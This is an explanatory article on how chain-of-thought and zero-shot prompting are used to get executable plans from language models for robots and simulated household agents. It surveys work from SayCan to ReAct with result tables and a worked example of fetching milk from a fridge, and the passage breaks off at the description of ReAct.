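# Chain-of-thought and zero-shot prompting for planning in embodied agents

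## Chain-of-thought, zero-shot prompting and plans for an embodied agent

An embodied agent, such as a robot, a simulated household helper or a character in a computer game, perceives a world and acts in it through a body. To complete a task it needs a plan, a sequence of actions in which each one makes the next possible. Since 2022 researchers have been asking large language models (LLMs) for such plans. An LLM is a neural network that has learned to predict text and can also answer questions, reason and issue commands in text. Often the researchers do not train the model and change only its prompt, either telling it to reason step by step or giving it a task it was never trained for. Researchers still disagree about how much of the agent's performance comes from the reasoning text and how much from other things, such as feedback from the world. The step-by-step technique is easiest to see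 in school arithmetic, where its early gains were large.

### Worked examples with the reasoning left in

A prompt is the text that a model receives and continues. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, sorts prompts by how many solved examples of the task they contain. A few-shot prompt contains several, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction. The examples give the model a pattern to continue but don't change its weights, the numbers set during training, so they affect only the output for prompts that include them.

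An ordinary few-shot prompt pairs questions with bare answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the working to each answer. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary prompt gives only the answer, 11, while theirs includes the steps: Roger starts with 5, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It replied 27 after the bare-answer example, but after the worked example it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. Eight worked examples raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

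Wei and colleagues varied the worked examples given to LaMDA, a smaller Google model, and found that accuracy improved only when the examples gave the steps in words before the answer. LaMDA solved 6.5% of the same problems after examples with bare answers and 14.3% after worked ones. Replacing the steps with a row of dots as long as the necessary equation gave 6.4%, so length alone did not help. The equation without words gave 5.4%. Reasoning placed after the answer gave 6.1%, which is evidence against the idea that the examples only help the model recall relevant facts.

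The chains of thought could also be wrong. Of 50 incorrect LaMDA answers that the team read, 54% contained serious errors of understanding or coherence. Models much smaller than 100 billion parameters tended to write fluent chains that made no sense, and often did worse than they did without writing out any reasoning. According to the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the necessary size has been falling since, partly because developers now fine-tune models to reason in steps.

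One test in the 2022 paper came close to robotics. The model had to turn each of 120 requests from SayCan, a Google robot project, into a sequence of robot actions from a fixed list. PaLM got 80.8% right after ordinary examples and 91.7% when the examples included a line of reasoning, a difference of about 13 requests. With reasoning examples written by two other members of the team, it scored 88.3% and 85.0%, so a fair part of the gain depended on who wrote the prompt. In the published example, someone asks for something that isn't a fruit. The reasoning concludes that the person wants food and that an energy bar will do, and the plan is to find the bar, pick it up, find the user and put it down. The reasoning covers only what the person meant, not where the bar is or whether the robot has a hand free to take it.

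### One sentence in place of the examples

Someone has to write those examples for each kind of task. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that a single sentence could replace them. Their method, zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting, queries the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step" where the answer would begin, so the model continues with reasoning. The second prompt repeats the first prompt and the model's reasoning, then adds a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence, and a small program takes the first number in the completion. The method uses a second query because, without worked examples to show the model how to finish its reply, the answer can appear anywhere in the text.

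On GSM8K the method raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 from 10.4% to 40.7%. With a hand-made prompt of eight worked examples, the same model reached 48.7%, only 8 points higher. The wording mattered a good deal. On MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems, the full sentence gave 78.7%, "Let's think" gave 57.5%, and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, close to the 17.7% the model scored with no such sentence. The single word "First," gave 77.3%, and SayCan's prompts for robot plans used the same cue.

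The gains did not extend to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. A household plan requires both steps that depend on one another, as in arithmetic, and unstated everyday knowledge about things like fridges and cups, so the arithmetic results are a weak guide to how reasoning prompts will affect a robot's planning.

### Reasoning that nobody asked for

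Few users now need to tell a model to "think step by step". *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) points out that developers train current models on data full of step-by-step solutions, and the models write that way without being asked. Developers also train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward), to reason at length before they answer, using what OpenAI's *Reasoning models* calls reasoning tokens. OpenAI's newer models can also reason between calls to outside tools, which is when an agent needs to. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini, already told developers that "think step by step" was unnecessary and could sometimes hinder performance.

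By late 2026, the reasoning is often mandatory. According to Anthropic's developer page *Thinking*, it cannot be turned off in Claude Fable 5.2 or Claude Opus 5.5. The UK AI Security Institute notes in the manual for its testing software that GPT-6 Astra also always reasons.

Measuring what the reasoning contributes requires a model that answers without it, which is difficult to arrange. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, compared two ways of getting a direct answer. They either asked for the answer alone, or wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and cut it off a few words later. Asking did not work well. Even when told not to show any working, 29 open-weight models still replied at length about a third of the time, and on mathematics most long replies contained real reasoning steps. On competition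 mathematics, with its reasoning mode off, the commercial model Qwen4-Max gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over answers it had been asked for, and 16.0 points over answers cut short.

The 2022 figures are probably less affected by models reasoning without being asked. Wei and colleagues compared against prompts whose examples gave only answers, and Ariel and colleagues found that five such examples nearly stopped the unrequested reasoning. But researchers testing a recent model on a robot could easily conclude that a reasoning prompt adds little, when they have shown only that the model was already reasoning without it.

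### Two meanings of zero-shot

Kojima and colleagues use "zero-shot" as the GPT-3 paper does, to mean that the prompt contains no worked examples. In an older machine learning usage, the term describes a system that can handle something absent from its training data. A standard example is an image classifier trained on horses but not zebras that recognises a zebra from the description "a horse with stripes".

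A method can be zero-shot in either sense without being zero-shot in the other. A model may have seen thousands of word problems in training and still answer a new one with no example in the prompt. Kojima and colleagues thought simple memorisation was unlikely in their case, but conceded that developers had published too little about the training data to be sure. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) had an LLM write household plans without training it on the task, which is why they called their paper *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*. But their prompt always included one solved task with its plan, so it was one-shot by the GPT-3 paper's definition.

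"Zero-shot" can mean that a model has no examples of the task in its prompt or that it saw none in training. Kojima and colleagues use the first sense, but *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023), a survey, explains their term as reasoning without having seen examples of the task in training. The two senses are easy to confuse because few-shot prompting moved the examples from the training data into the prompt, and "zero-shot" came to describe the prompt as well. The difference matters for robots because a planner with no example in its prompt has to get the form of the robot's commands from an instruction or guess it, while a planner that has had no training on the task may still have a complete sample plan to copy.

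### A cup of milk

Suppose a one-handed robot stands at a table holding a cup, and someone wants milk in it. The milk is in a closed fridge. The robot can open and close doors in this kitchen without a free hand, for example by nudging them with its elbow. An LLM proposes the plan "walk to fridge, grab milk, walk to table, pour." The plan sounds reasonable but fails at the second step, because the fridge is still closed and the robot's only hand is holding the cup.

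The state is the set of facts that hold at a given moment, here that the robot is at the table, its hand holds the cup, the milk is in the fridge and the fridge is closed. An action has preconditions, facts that must hold before it can succeed, and effects, the facts that it changes. Call the starting state s₀ and the state after step i sᵢ. A plan a₁, …, aₙ is executable from s₀ if, for every step i,

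- the environment accepts the command aᵢ, which makes it an admissible action ("fetch the milk somehow" would not be one), and
- every precondition of aᵢ holds in sᵢ₋₁.

The state sᵢ is sᵢ₋₁ without the facts that aᵢ makes false and with the facts it makes true. Huang and colleagues define executability in much the same way and distinguish it from correctness. For example, a program that makes the agent wander around the house can run without errors but accomplish nothing.

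In the milk plan, "walk to fridge" succeeds because it has no preconditions. "Grab milk" then fails because it needs an open fridge and an empty hand, but the fridge is closed and the robot is holding a cup. The plan must include both opening the fridge and putting down the cup. A working plan takes seven steps.

| Step | Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put down cup | Hand holds cup, robot at table | Cup on table, hand empty |
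| 2 | Walk to fridge | None | Robot at fridge |
| 3 | Open fridge | Robot at fridge, fridge closed | Fridge open |
| 4 | Grab milk | Robot at fridge, fridge open, hand empty | Hand holds milk |
| 5 | Close fridge | Robot at fridge, fridge open | Fridge closed |
| 6 | Walk to table | None | Robot at table |
| 7 | Pour | Hand holds milk, robot at table, cup on table | Milk in cup |

The robot has to put the cup down before it leaves the table, because the cup must be there for step 7. Step 5 works only because the robot can close the fridge without a free hand. Its only hand is holding the milk, so if the door required a free one, the plan would need another repair.

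Reasoning text that caught both errors might run like this:

> I am at the table and my only hand is holding the cup. The milk is in the fridge, and the fridge is closed. To take the milk I need an open fridge and an empty hand. So I put the cup down here, where I will pour, and then go and open the fridge. Once I have the milk I close the fridge and come back.

This helps because it puts the state next to the preconditions before the first command. Not every chain of thought does this. For example, "First I go to the fridge, because that is where the milk is; then I bring the milk to the table; finally I pour it into the cup" leads to the broken plan. A model also can't reliably reason about a closed door if its prompt doesn't mention one.

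So far the model has written the whole plan before the robot moves. This is open-loop planning, and it is how Huang and colleagues worked: they allowed one plan per task and ruled out trial and error. In closed-loop planning the model chooses further actions after seeing the results of earlier ones. Put the careless planner in a kitchen that reports one error at a time, and the run might go as follows. It walks to the fridge and tries to grab the milk, and the kitchen refuses because the fridge is closed. It opens the fridge and tries again, and the kitchen refuses because the hand is full. It walks back to the table, puts down the cup, returns to the fridge, grabs the milk, walks to the table and pours. That makes ten commands, two of them refused, and the milk is in the cup with no foresight whatever. (With a real robot, a failed grab might cost a broken cup.)

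The fridge, however, is still open. Neither walking to the table nor pouring requires a closed fridge, so leaving out "close fridge" blocks nothing, in this run or in the seven-step plan. This is a latent failure, an error that gives no signal but still spoils the result. The planner can learn from a refused command that its hand is full or the door is shut, but no command will be refused because the milk is going warm. The planner will close the fridge only if its reasoning includes that step or the person who set the task asked for it.

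## Turning a language model's plan into actions a robot can execute, 2022

If a language model writes "fetch some milk from the refrigerator" but the robot accepts only commands like "open fridge" and "grab milk", the robot can't execute the plan. In 2022, several research groups worked on this problem without training the language model any further. They translated its sentences into commands, made it choose commands from a fixed list, or had it write a computer program.

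### Matching each step to an allowed command

Huang and colleagues tested their household planner in VirtualHome, a simulated home where a character can perform 42 basic actions such as walk, open, grab and pour, usually on a named object. Crowd workers had already written plans for 292 household tasks in VirtualHome, from "get glass of milk" to "pay bills". The team used 88 of the tasks for testing and kept the other 204, with their plans, as a pool of examples.

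The team scored the plans on whether they could be executed and whether they would complete the task. They used VirtualHome to check whether each plan was executable and averaged the results over seven simulated homes. No program could reliably decide whether a plan for "entertain" or "decorate it" had worked, so ten people hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, read the plans and judged, yes or no, whether the steps would complete the task.

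The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, first wrote its plans freely after seeing one example. The judges accepted 77.9% of them, compared with 70.1% of the plans written by people. The comparison favors GPT-3, because the people had to build their plans from VirtualHome's limited set of actions. Only 7.8% of GPT-3's plans would run in VirtualHome. Its plan for the dirty dishes, for example, included "dry dishes", which VirtualHome has no action for.

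The team's solution uses two language models. The planning model, GPT-3 or OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, proposes steps. A much smaller model, Sentence-RoBERTa, turns phrases into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for phrases with similar meanings.

1. Find the solved task whose name is most similar to the new task's name, and put it in the prompt with its plan.
2. Sample several versions of the next step from the planning model.
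3. Compare every version with each of the 47,522 actions that VirtualHome allows, and pick the action with the highest score.
4. Add that action to the prompt, in place of the model's own wording, and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when more than half of the versions are empty or when the best score falls below a threshold.

The score of an admissible action a is

score(a) = max over â of [ C(f(â), f(a)) + β · P(â) ]

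Here â is one of the planning model's versions of the step, and f gives a phrase's embedding. C is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which is 1 when they point the same way. P(â) is the average log-probability that the planning model assigned to the words of â, and β is its weight, which the team set to 0.3. Since a log-probability is never above zero, an unlikely phrase loses points. If the model writes "take the milk out", with an average log-probability of −0.5 and a similarity of 0.80 to the command "grab milk", the score is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. The version "obtain a carton of milk" might be closer to the command, with a similarity of 0.85, but if its average log-probability is −1.5, it scores only 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.40. "Grab milk" keeps the higher score, 0.65, and the procedure chooses it if no other action scores higher.

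| Planner | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 70.1% |
| GPT-3 175B, writing freely | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| Codex 12B, writing freely | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| GPT-3 175B, with matching | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| Codex 12B, with matching | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-3 13B, fine-tuned on the solved tasks | 66.1% | 64.9% |

Matching steps to VirtualHome actions made far more plans executable, but the judges rated the plans less correct. The drop in correctness is less certain than the gain in executability, because the judges differed enough to give GPT-3's two correctness figures standard errors of 6 and 8 points. Huang and colleagues read the plans and found two main causes for the drop. Some steps, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", combine several actions and match no single action in VirtualHome. Other plans stopped early because no available action was close enough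 to the next step. GPT-3's plans shrank from an average of 9.7 steps to 7.4.

Some matched plans in the published samples went wrong. Asked to give milk to the cat, GPT-3 writing freely planned to go to the fridge, open it, grab the milk and pour it into a bowl. With matching, the plan was to find the cat, touch the cat, open the fridge, touch the milk and pour it into a bowl. Each step is an allowed action, but none of them is picking up the milk. The matched plan for "pick up toys" was to find a toy, turn to it, point at it and wash it, and the plan for "put on your shoes" had the same steps for the shoes. The pattern probably came from whichever example the procedure had put in the prompt.

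The judges' verdicts should also be read with caution, since people can skip over missing steps in a plan just as a model can. Small models sometimes reduced "go to sleep" to the single step "go to bed", and Huang and colleagues suspected that judges passed such plans too easily. A stricter measure counts only plans that ran and that at least 70% of judges accepted. Human-written plans met it 65.9% of the time, and every model fell well short of that.

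The team then removed the parts of the procedure one at a time. The table gives the share of plans that remained executable.

| Version | Codex 12B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 78.6% | 73.1% |
| No matching to allowed actions | 31.5% | 36.0% |
| Same example for every task | 50.9% | 60.8% |
| Matching only after the whole plan is written | 55.2% | 40.1% |

Matching the model's steps to commands that VirtualHome could use mattered most. For GPT-3, matching each step as the model generated it mattered nearly as much, because each later step then followed from a usable command. The choice of example added 28 points for Codex and 12 for GPT-3, so this "zero-shot" planner still relied on a stock of 204 solved tasks.

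Matching ensures that each step is an admissible action, but it does not directly ensure that the action's preconditions hold. The procedure uses no observations of the home, so the planner cannot find out, for example, whether the fridge is open. About a quarter of matched plans still failed, presumably because a precondition did not hold or because that particular home lacked the object.

### Multiplying usefulness by the chance of success

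Google's SayCan project took the state of the room into account. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) used a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen with 15 objects and five known locations. The robot had a set of skills, which are ready-made behaviours that a planner can call by name, such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table".

SayCan uses a language model, PaLM, to score the robot's skills instead of having it write commands. A language model can assign a probability to any continuation of a text, so SayCan adds the name of each skill as the next step after the request and the steps so far. The probability PaLM assigns to that name is the score for how well the skill fits the request.

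A second score estimates whether the skill would work at that moment. For picking things up, this score comes from a value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how much reward an agent can expect from its current state. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the expected reward is the probability of success. The value function takes the robot's camera image and the name of the skill, so "pick up the apple" gets a high value when an apple is in view and a low one when the robot faces an empty room.

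The robot carries out the skill with the highest product:

π* = argmax over π of p(c_π | s, ℓ_π) · p(ℓ_π | i, earlier steps)

Here ℓ_π is the name of skill π, i is the instruction, s is the current state and c_π is the event that the skill succeeds. Multiplying the two numbers assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress on the request, and that a skill that succeeds makes progress with the probability the language model gave its name. After each skill, the program adds the skill's name to the prompt and scores all the options again, until "done" scores highest.

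Suppose someone asks for a sponge that is in another part of the kitchen, and a cola can is right in front of the robot. The first round might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Skill | Language model | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.055 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.270 |
| Pick up the cola can | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.038 |
| Done | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

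The robot would have tried to grab a sponge that was not there if it had followed the language model alone, and it would have picked up the can if it had considered only the chance of success. Multiplying the two scores leads it to find the sponge first. In the next round, with the sponge in view, "pick up the sponge" might get 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 and easily score highest.

This checks only some preconditions. The chance of success for moving somewhere depended on distance, and "done" had a fixed value of 0.1 so that the robot would stop if nothing else was feasible. Ahn and colleagues set the chance of success for putting an object down to 1 even when the hand was empty, reasoning that the language model would propose it only after a pick-up.

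Ahn and colleagues also describe their results as zero-shot, meaning that the robot had no training on the long requests in the test. To train its skills, however, people steered a fleet of ten robots by hand for 11 months and recorded 68,000 demonstrations. The prompt also held 17 worked requests. In a text-only simulation with 50 instructions, the system planned 10% of them correctly with no examples, 64% with one and 88% with all 17. Much of the difficulty without examples was that the model failed to stop at the right point. When the team ignored whether a plan ended in "done", about half of the plans were correct without any examples.

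The main test of SayCan gave the robot 101 requests, both in the mock kitchen where it had learned its skills and in a real kitchen. Three people judged whether the chosen skills suited each request, and three judged from videos whether the robot achieved it; two out of three had to agree. In the mock kitchen, SayCan planned 84% of the requests correctly and completed 74%. In the real kitchen, it planned almost as many correctly, 81%, but completed only 60%.

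Two comparisons on the same requests isolate the benefit of checking whether a skill is likely to succeed in the kitchen. In one, the robot took the skill the language model scored highest, ignoring its chance of success. In the other, PaLM wrote its plan freely and the program matched each step to the most similar skill, much as Huang and colleagues had done.

| Correct plans, mock kitchen | Requests | SayCan | Language model's score only | Free writing, then matching |
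|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single skill | 15 | 100% | 73% | 87% |
| Indirectly named objects | 15 | 67% | 53% | 53% |
| Different starting states | 11 | 64% | 18% | 36% |
| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 67% | 60% |
| All 101 requests | 101 | 84% | 67% | 74% |

The total includes three further groups of requests, on which the methods differed less. In their introduction, Ahn and colleagues write that grounding the model in this way "nearly doubles the performance" of the ungrounded versions. Their planning results don't support that. Grounding roughly halves the errors compared with the weaker ungrounded version and reduces them by less compared with the stronger one. As one would expect, it helps most with requests that begin from different states, for example when the robot already has the can in its hand and stands at the wrong counter. SayCan got seven of those 11 right, while using the language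 model's score alone got two right. But 11 is a small sample, and SayCan still failed on four, mostly because a value function misjudged what was possible.

The language model accounted for 65% of SayCan's planning errors. In long tasks it tended to end the plan too soon, for example after bringing only the first of two objects, and a check on the current step can't catch that mistake. It also handled negation badly, as in "a snack that isn't an apple". A better model produced more correct plans, 84% with PaLM compared with 70% with FLAN, a Google model with 137 billion parameters.

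The team added skills for drawers and gave the robot 21 requests, such as putting a cola can away. It planned all 21 correctly but completed only a third of them, because it often did not open the drawer wide enough or close it fully. With only one arm, it also had the same problem as the robot with the cup. To bring chips from a drawer, it had to take them out, put them on the counter, close the drawer and pick the chips up again.

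SayCan observes the kitchen before each skill, so it isn't purely open-loop, but it records each skill as completed whether or not it worked. If the robot's grip slips, it may continue to the delivery step without the object. Later systems addressed this by reporting the result of each action back to the model. Researchers in 2026 still have general-purpose models choose among named robot skills.

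### A line of explanation before the plan

Ahn and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting to address SayCan's trouble with negation. They added a line headed "Explanation" to each example in the prompt, stating what the user wants and what the robot will bring. For a new request, PaLM first writes an explanation freely. The program then adds it to the prompt and scores the skills as before. When asked for a fruit-flavoured drink without caffeine, PaLM wrote that it would bring the lime soda, and the system then produced the correct five-step plan.

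The evidence for this variant is limited. Ahn and colleagues published three successful examples but no success rate, so it is unclear how often the explanation fixed a plan that would otherwise have failed. Unlike the ordinary prompt, the new prompt also began with a list of the objects and locations in the kitchen. That list may have helped the model choose an available item, such as lime soda, even without an explanation.

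The 120-request test by Wei and colleagues is better controlled, because they gave the model the same six worked examples with and without a line of reasoning. They also tested models other than PaLM, and PaLM gained the most among the strong ones.

| Model | Plans only | Reasoning, then plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 1.3B | 20.8% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | 17.5% | 35.0% |
| PaLM 8B | 34.2% | 40.0% |
| PaLM 62B | 65.8% | 70.0% |
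| GPT-3 175B | 81.7% | 87.5% |
| Codex | 85.8% | 88.3% |
| PaLM 540B | 80.8% | 91.7% |

Codex gained three requests out of 120 and the largest GPT-3 gained seven. These gains are small compared with the effect of model size. Going from PaLM 62B to PaLM 540B added 15 points without any reasoning.

Two checks that Wei and colleagues had run on arithmetic gave similar results on robot planning. PaLM scored 83.3% when the explanation came after the plan, close to its score without an explanation. It scored 74.2% when a row of dots replaced the explanation, which was worse than leaving the explanation out.

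As in the energy-bar example, the reasoning in this test could only help the model interpret the request. SayCan did badly on requests that named objects indirectly, such as "something to quench my thirst", and an explanation is well suited to those. The value functions corrected other errors, in which the request was clear but the robot could not carry out the skill from where it stood. Nobody in 2022 measured both methods on the same requests, so it is hard to say how far the two gains would add up.

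### Plans written as programs

A plan written as a program can include checks, so the model can write it in advance and the plan can still respond to the state of the room when it runs. *ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) uses a prompt written like the start of a Python file. The prompt imports the actions the robot can perform, lists the objects in the room, and gives three complete example plans as functions. Its last line names a new function, and the model fills in the body. Because the prompt lists the actions and objects, the model tends to use only those, so no second model is needed to match its wording to them afterwards.

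The plans also contain assertions, statements of what must be true before the next action, each with a recovery step in case it is not. In ProgPrompt's notation, which looks like Python but is not quite valid Python, part of a plan for the milk might read:

```
# take the milk out of the fridge
assert('close' to 'fridge')
    else: find('fridge')
assert('fridge' is 'opened')
    else: open('fridge')
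grab('milk')
```

The program opens the fridge only if it is closed, so the model can generate the plan before the fridge's state is known. An assertion is a precondition written into the plan. The model has to generate each assertion, and this fragment has none about the hand. Adding "hand is empty, or else put the cup on the table" would not be enough, because that recovery step has its own precondition. The robot must be near the table, and by then it is at the fridge.

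Singh and colleagues tested this in VirtualHome on ten tasks with five runs each. They counted a run as successful only if it met every condition in a recorded final state. They also measured the share of individual actions that were executable and the share of goal conditions that the plan achieved. All rows below use GPT-3.

| Prompt | Successful runs | Executable actions | Goal conditions met |
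|---|---|---|---|
| Program with comments and assertions | 34% | 84% | 65% |
| Program with comments only | 28% | 82% | 56% |
| Program with assertions only | 30% | 65% | 58% |
| Program with neither | 18% | 68% | 42% |
| Examples in ordinary sentences | 0% | 36% | 42% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 0% | 45% | 21% |

The comments are short notes such as "take the milk out of the fridge", and Singh and colleagues liken them to a chain of thought. The comments raised the share of executable actions by 14 to 19 percentage points. Assertions hardly changed that share, but they helped more plans reach the goal. Each version of the prompt was run only 50 times. The full prompt succeeded 17 times, compared with 14 without assertions, 15 without comments and nine without either. The change from sentences to programs looks more important than either addition, because the sentences never succeeded.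 Codex, which OpenAI had trained on code, did better, with 40% of its runs successful.

The 0% success rate is not enough to judge the earlier method, because the success measure was strict. A plan that left the cooked salmon on the counter could fail because the recorded solution had left it on the table. Singh and colleagues also measured executability over single actions, while Huang and colleagues measured it over whole plans.

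Executable plans often failed to do the job. In all five runs of "make toast", every action was executable, but none of the runs succeeded. "Throw away apple" worked every time, perhaps because one of the three examples was "throw away the lime". But "wash the plate" never worked, although another example was "wash mug". Singh and colleagues also found plans in which the agent located an object in a cabinet but did not open the cabinet to get it. The model had not written the assertions that should have caught this.

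In simulation, the program could check its assertions against perfect information about the state. The team could not track the state reliably on a real robot arm, so they left the assertions out. The arm needed only one command, which picks up an object and puts it on or in another, and it succeeded in seven of nine runs. One run failed because of a gripper error, and the other failed because the model mistook a soup can for a bottle. The physical test shows that a program-like prompt can limit a model to the robot's commands, but it did not test whether the assertions work outside a simulator. Researchers were still retesting ProgPrompt in 2026.

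In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) let the model, Codex, write more of the robot's behaviour. A planner that chooses from a list of skills can't carry out "move the cola can a bit to the right" unless somebody has built a skill for that. Codex instead wrote a short program that moves the gripper towards the can until a sensor detects the can between the fingers, closes the gripper, reads its position, adds a small number to one coordinate, moves there and lets go.

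The first part of that program is a loop, which repeats an action until a condition holds. A ProgPrompt assertion checks a fact once and makes one repair, but a loop keeps checking without calling the language model again, so the robot can respond to each new reading as it moves. Codex could write such loops without an example loop in its prompt. When told to move a red block 5 centimetres at a time while the block was to the left of a blue bowl, it wrote a loop that measured both positions before every move.

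Liang and colleagues compared this with two other methods on a simulated table of coloured blocks and bowls, with 50 trials per task. One was a planner that wrote its steps in ordinary language, and the other was CLIPort, a system trained on 30,000 demonstrations. On multi-step tasks with instructions and objects new to all three methods, the programs succeeded 80% of the time, the language planner 64% and CLIPort 0%. On tasks that needed geometry, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line, the programs succeeded 62% of the time with new instructions. The language planner could not attempt these tasks because its steps contained no coordinates. CLIPort did better than the programs on the geometric tasks it had been trained on, succeeding 97% of the time against their 89%.

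Writing the programs in stages also improved them. Codex could call a function that did not exist yet, and the system would then prompt it to write that function and any others that function needed. Liang and colleagues regard this as a kind of chain of thought. On 37 programming problems from robotics, the largest Codex model passed the tests on 95% when it worked in stages and 81% when it wrote everything at once. A smaller Codex model gained only 3 percentage points. The computer runs each of these intermediate steps, unlike an explanation in words, so an error in one is likely to show up in the result.

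A loop still depends on the sensors and commands it uses. If the detector never reports the can, the loop for grasping it never ends. Liang and colleagues note that their programs can use only what the perception software can describe and the available commands can do. The system also assumes every request is feasible and cannot check beforehand whether a program is correct. The team demonstrated the method on several real robots but measured success only in simulation.

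Later systems also generated programs but supervised them as they ran. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes some that convert the programs into behaviour trees, which limit what the robot can do and return feedback during execution, and others that write, run and monitor code in a continuous loop. In both, the harness, the program that connects the model to the world, does more of the checking. Another survey, *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), still identifies physical grounding as the central bottleneck. Code uses exact symbols, but a gripper closing on a can is affected by friction, imperfect calibration and chance.

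## Reasoning between actions, with feedback, 2022–2026

A plan written in advance works only if every step in it works. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the steps before it. A plan of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, the seven-step milk plan works about 70% of the time, and a 27-step plan works only a quarter of the time:

0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.25

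Now let the agent notice every failure and repeat the failed step once. A step is lost only if both tries fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the chance of finishing becomes

(1 − 0.05²)²⁷ ≈ 0.93

A single retry does as much here as raising the reliability of every skill from 95% to 99.75%, which would probably be much harder.

The calculation assumes that the agent notices each failure, that the step can be repeated afterward, and that the second try has the same chance of success as the first. On a real robot, all of these assumptions can fail. A dropped egg can't be picked up again, and a gripper too small for a jar will fail on it every time. If the agent notices only a fraction d of its failures, a step succeeds with probability p + (1 − p)·d·p. With half the failures noticed, the 27-step plan succeeds 49% of the time. For a latent failure, such as the fridge left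 open, d is zero. Success therefore depends on what feedback the planner gets after each action and whether it can respond with something better than the same command.

### Telling the planner what happened

SayCan's prompt gave its planner no sign of whether a skill had worked. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Inner Monologue*, a Google project that included several SayCan researchers, added written reports to the prompt after each action. They did not train the language model any further. The reports came in four kinds:

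- *Success* reports state whether the last skill worked.
- *Object* reports list the objects that the robot can see.
- *Scene* reports state which parts of the goal the robot has achieved so far.
- *Human* feedback is a person's answer to a question that the model asks.

The team first tested the reports on a simulated arm that moved blocks and bowls around a table. They added random errors to its camera images and movements, and ran eight tasks 50 times each. The planner was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Averaged over the tasks, it succeeded 38% of the time with only object reports, 43% with object and success reports, and 51% with object and scene reports.

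The gains varied a lot by task. The success rate for putting blocks into bowls of the same colour rose from 56% to 70% with success reports and to 82% with scene reports. Gathering all the blocks in one corner or on one side stayed at about 30% with every kind of report. The planner that received scene reports also wrote out its reasoning about the goal, so its lead can't be credited to the reports alone. The team included this step because they found it kept the planner's interpretation of the goal more consistent.

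On a real robot arm with random errors of a few millimetres, a planner that listed the objects only at the start succeeded in 20% of runs. The two tasks were finishing a stack of three blocks and sorting groceries, with ten runs each. Listing the objects after every step raised the success rate to 45%, reporting whether each action had succeeded raised it to 40%, and doing both raised it to 90%. Without updated lists, the planner left out objects that had been hidden behind others at the start. Without success reports, it never repeated a pick that had missed.

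Finally, the team returned to SayCan's office kitchen to compare SayCan with versions that received feedback. In half of the conditions, a person deliberately made the robot's skills fail. The table covers 120 trials in total, so the figures in individual cells are rough estimates.

| Kitchen tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success and object reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
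| Handling objects and moving around | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Handling objects, with interference | 12.5% | 25% | 33.3% |
| Handling and moving, with interference | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Drawers, with interference | 0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Interference brought SayCan's success rate close to zero, as the calculation above would suggest for a planner that can't detect failures. With reports of failures, the model could also change its approach. In one test, the team asked it to put any two blocks in a purple bowl and made the purple block too heavy to lift. After the attempt failed and the model received a hint that the block was too heavy, it proposed finding a lighter one.

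Huang, Xia and colleagues list several failures involving the feedback reports. If the success detector missed a success, the robot repeated the work. If it reported a success that had not happened, the planner moved on from a failed step. Sometimes the planner ignored the reports and chose skills for objects that were not there. The feedback was also better than a robot could have produced on its own at the time, because a person supplied the object reports in the kitchen and a script supplied all the reports in simulation.

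### Thoughts between commands

Inner Monologue mostly gave the model more to read. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, gave it room to write. Let A be the set of commands that the environment accepts and L the set of all pieces of text. An ordinary agent chooses its next action from A. A ReAct agent chooses from

Â = A ∪ L

At each turn, the model receives the context cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains all observations o and actions a so far. If it writes a command from A, the environment changes and returns a new observation. If it writes text from L, called a thought, the environment doesn't change, but the thought stays in the context and can influence later choices. Each thought takes one more turn and some computation.

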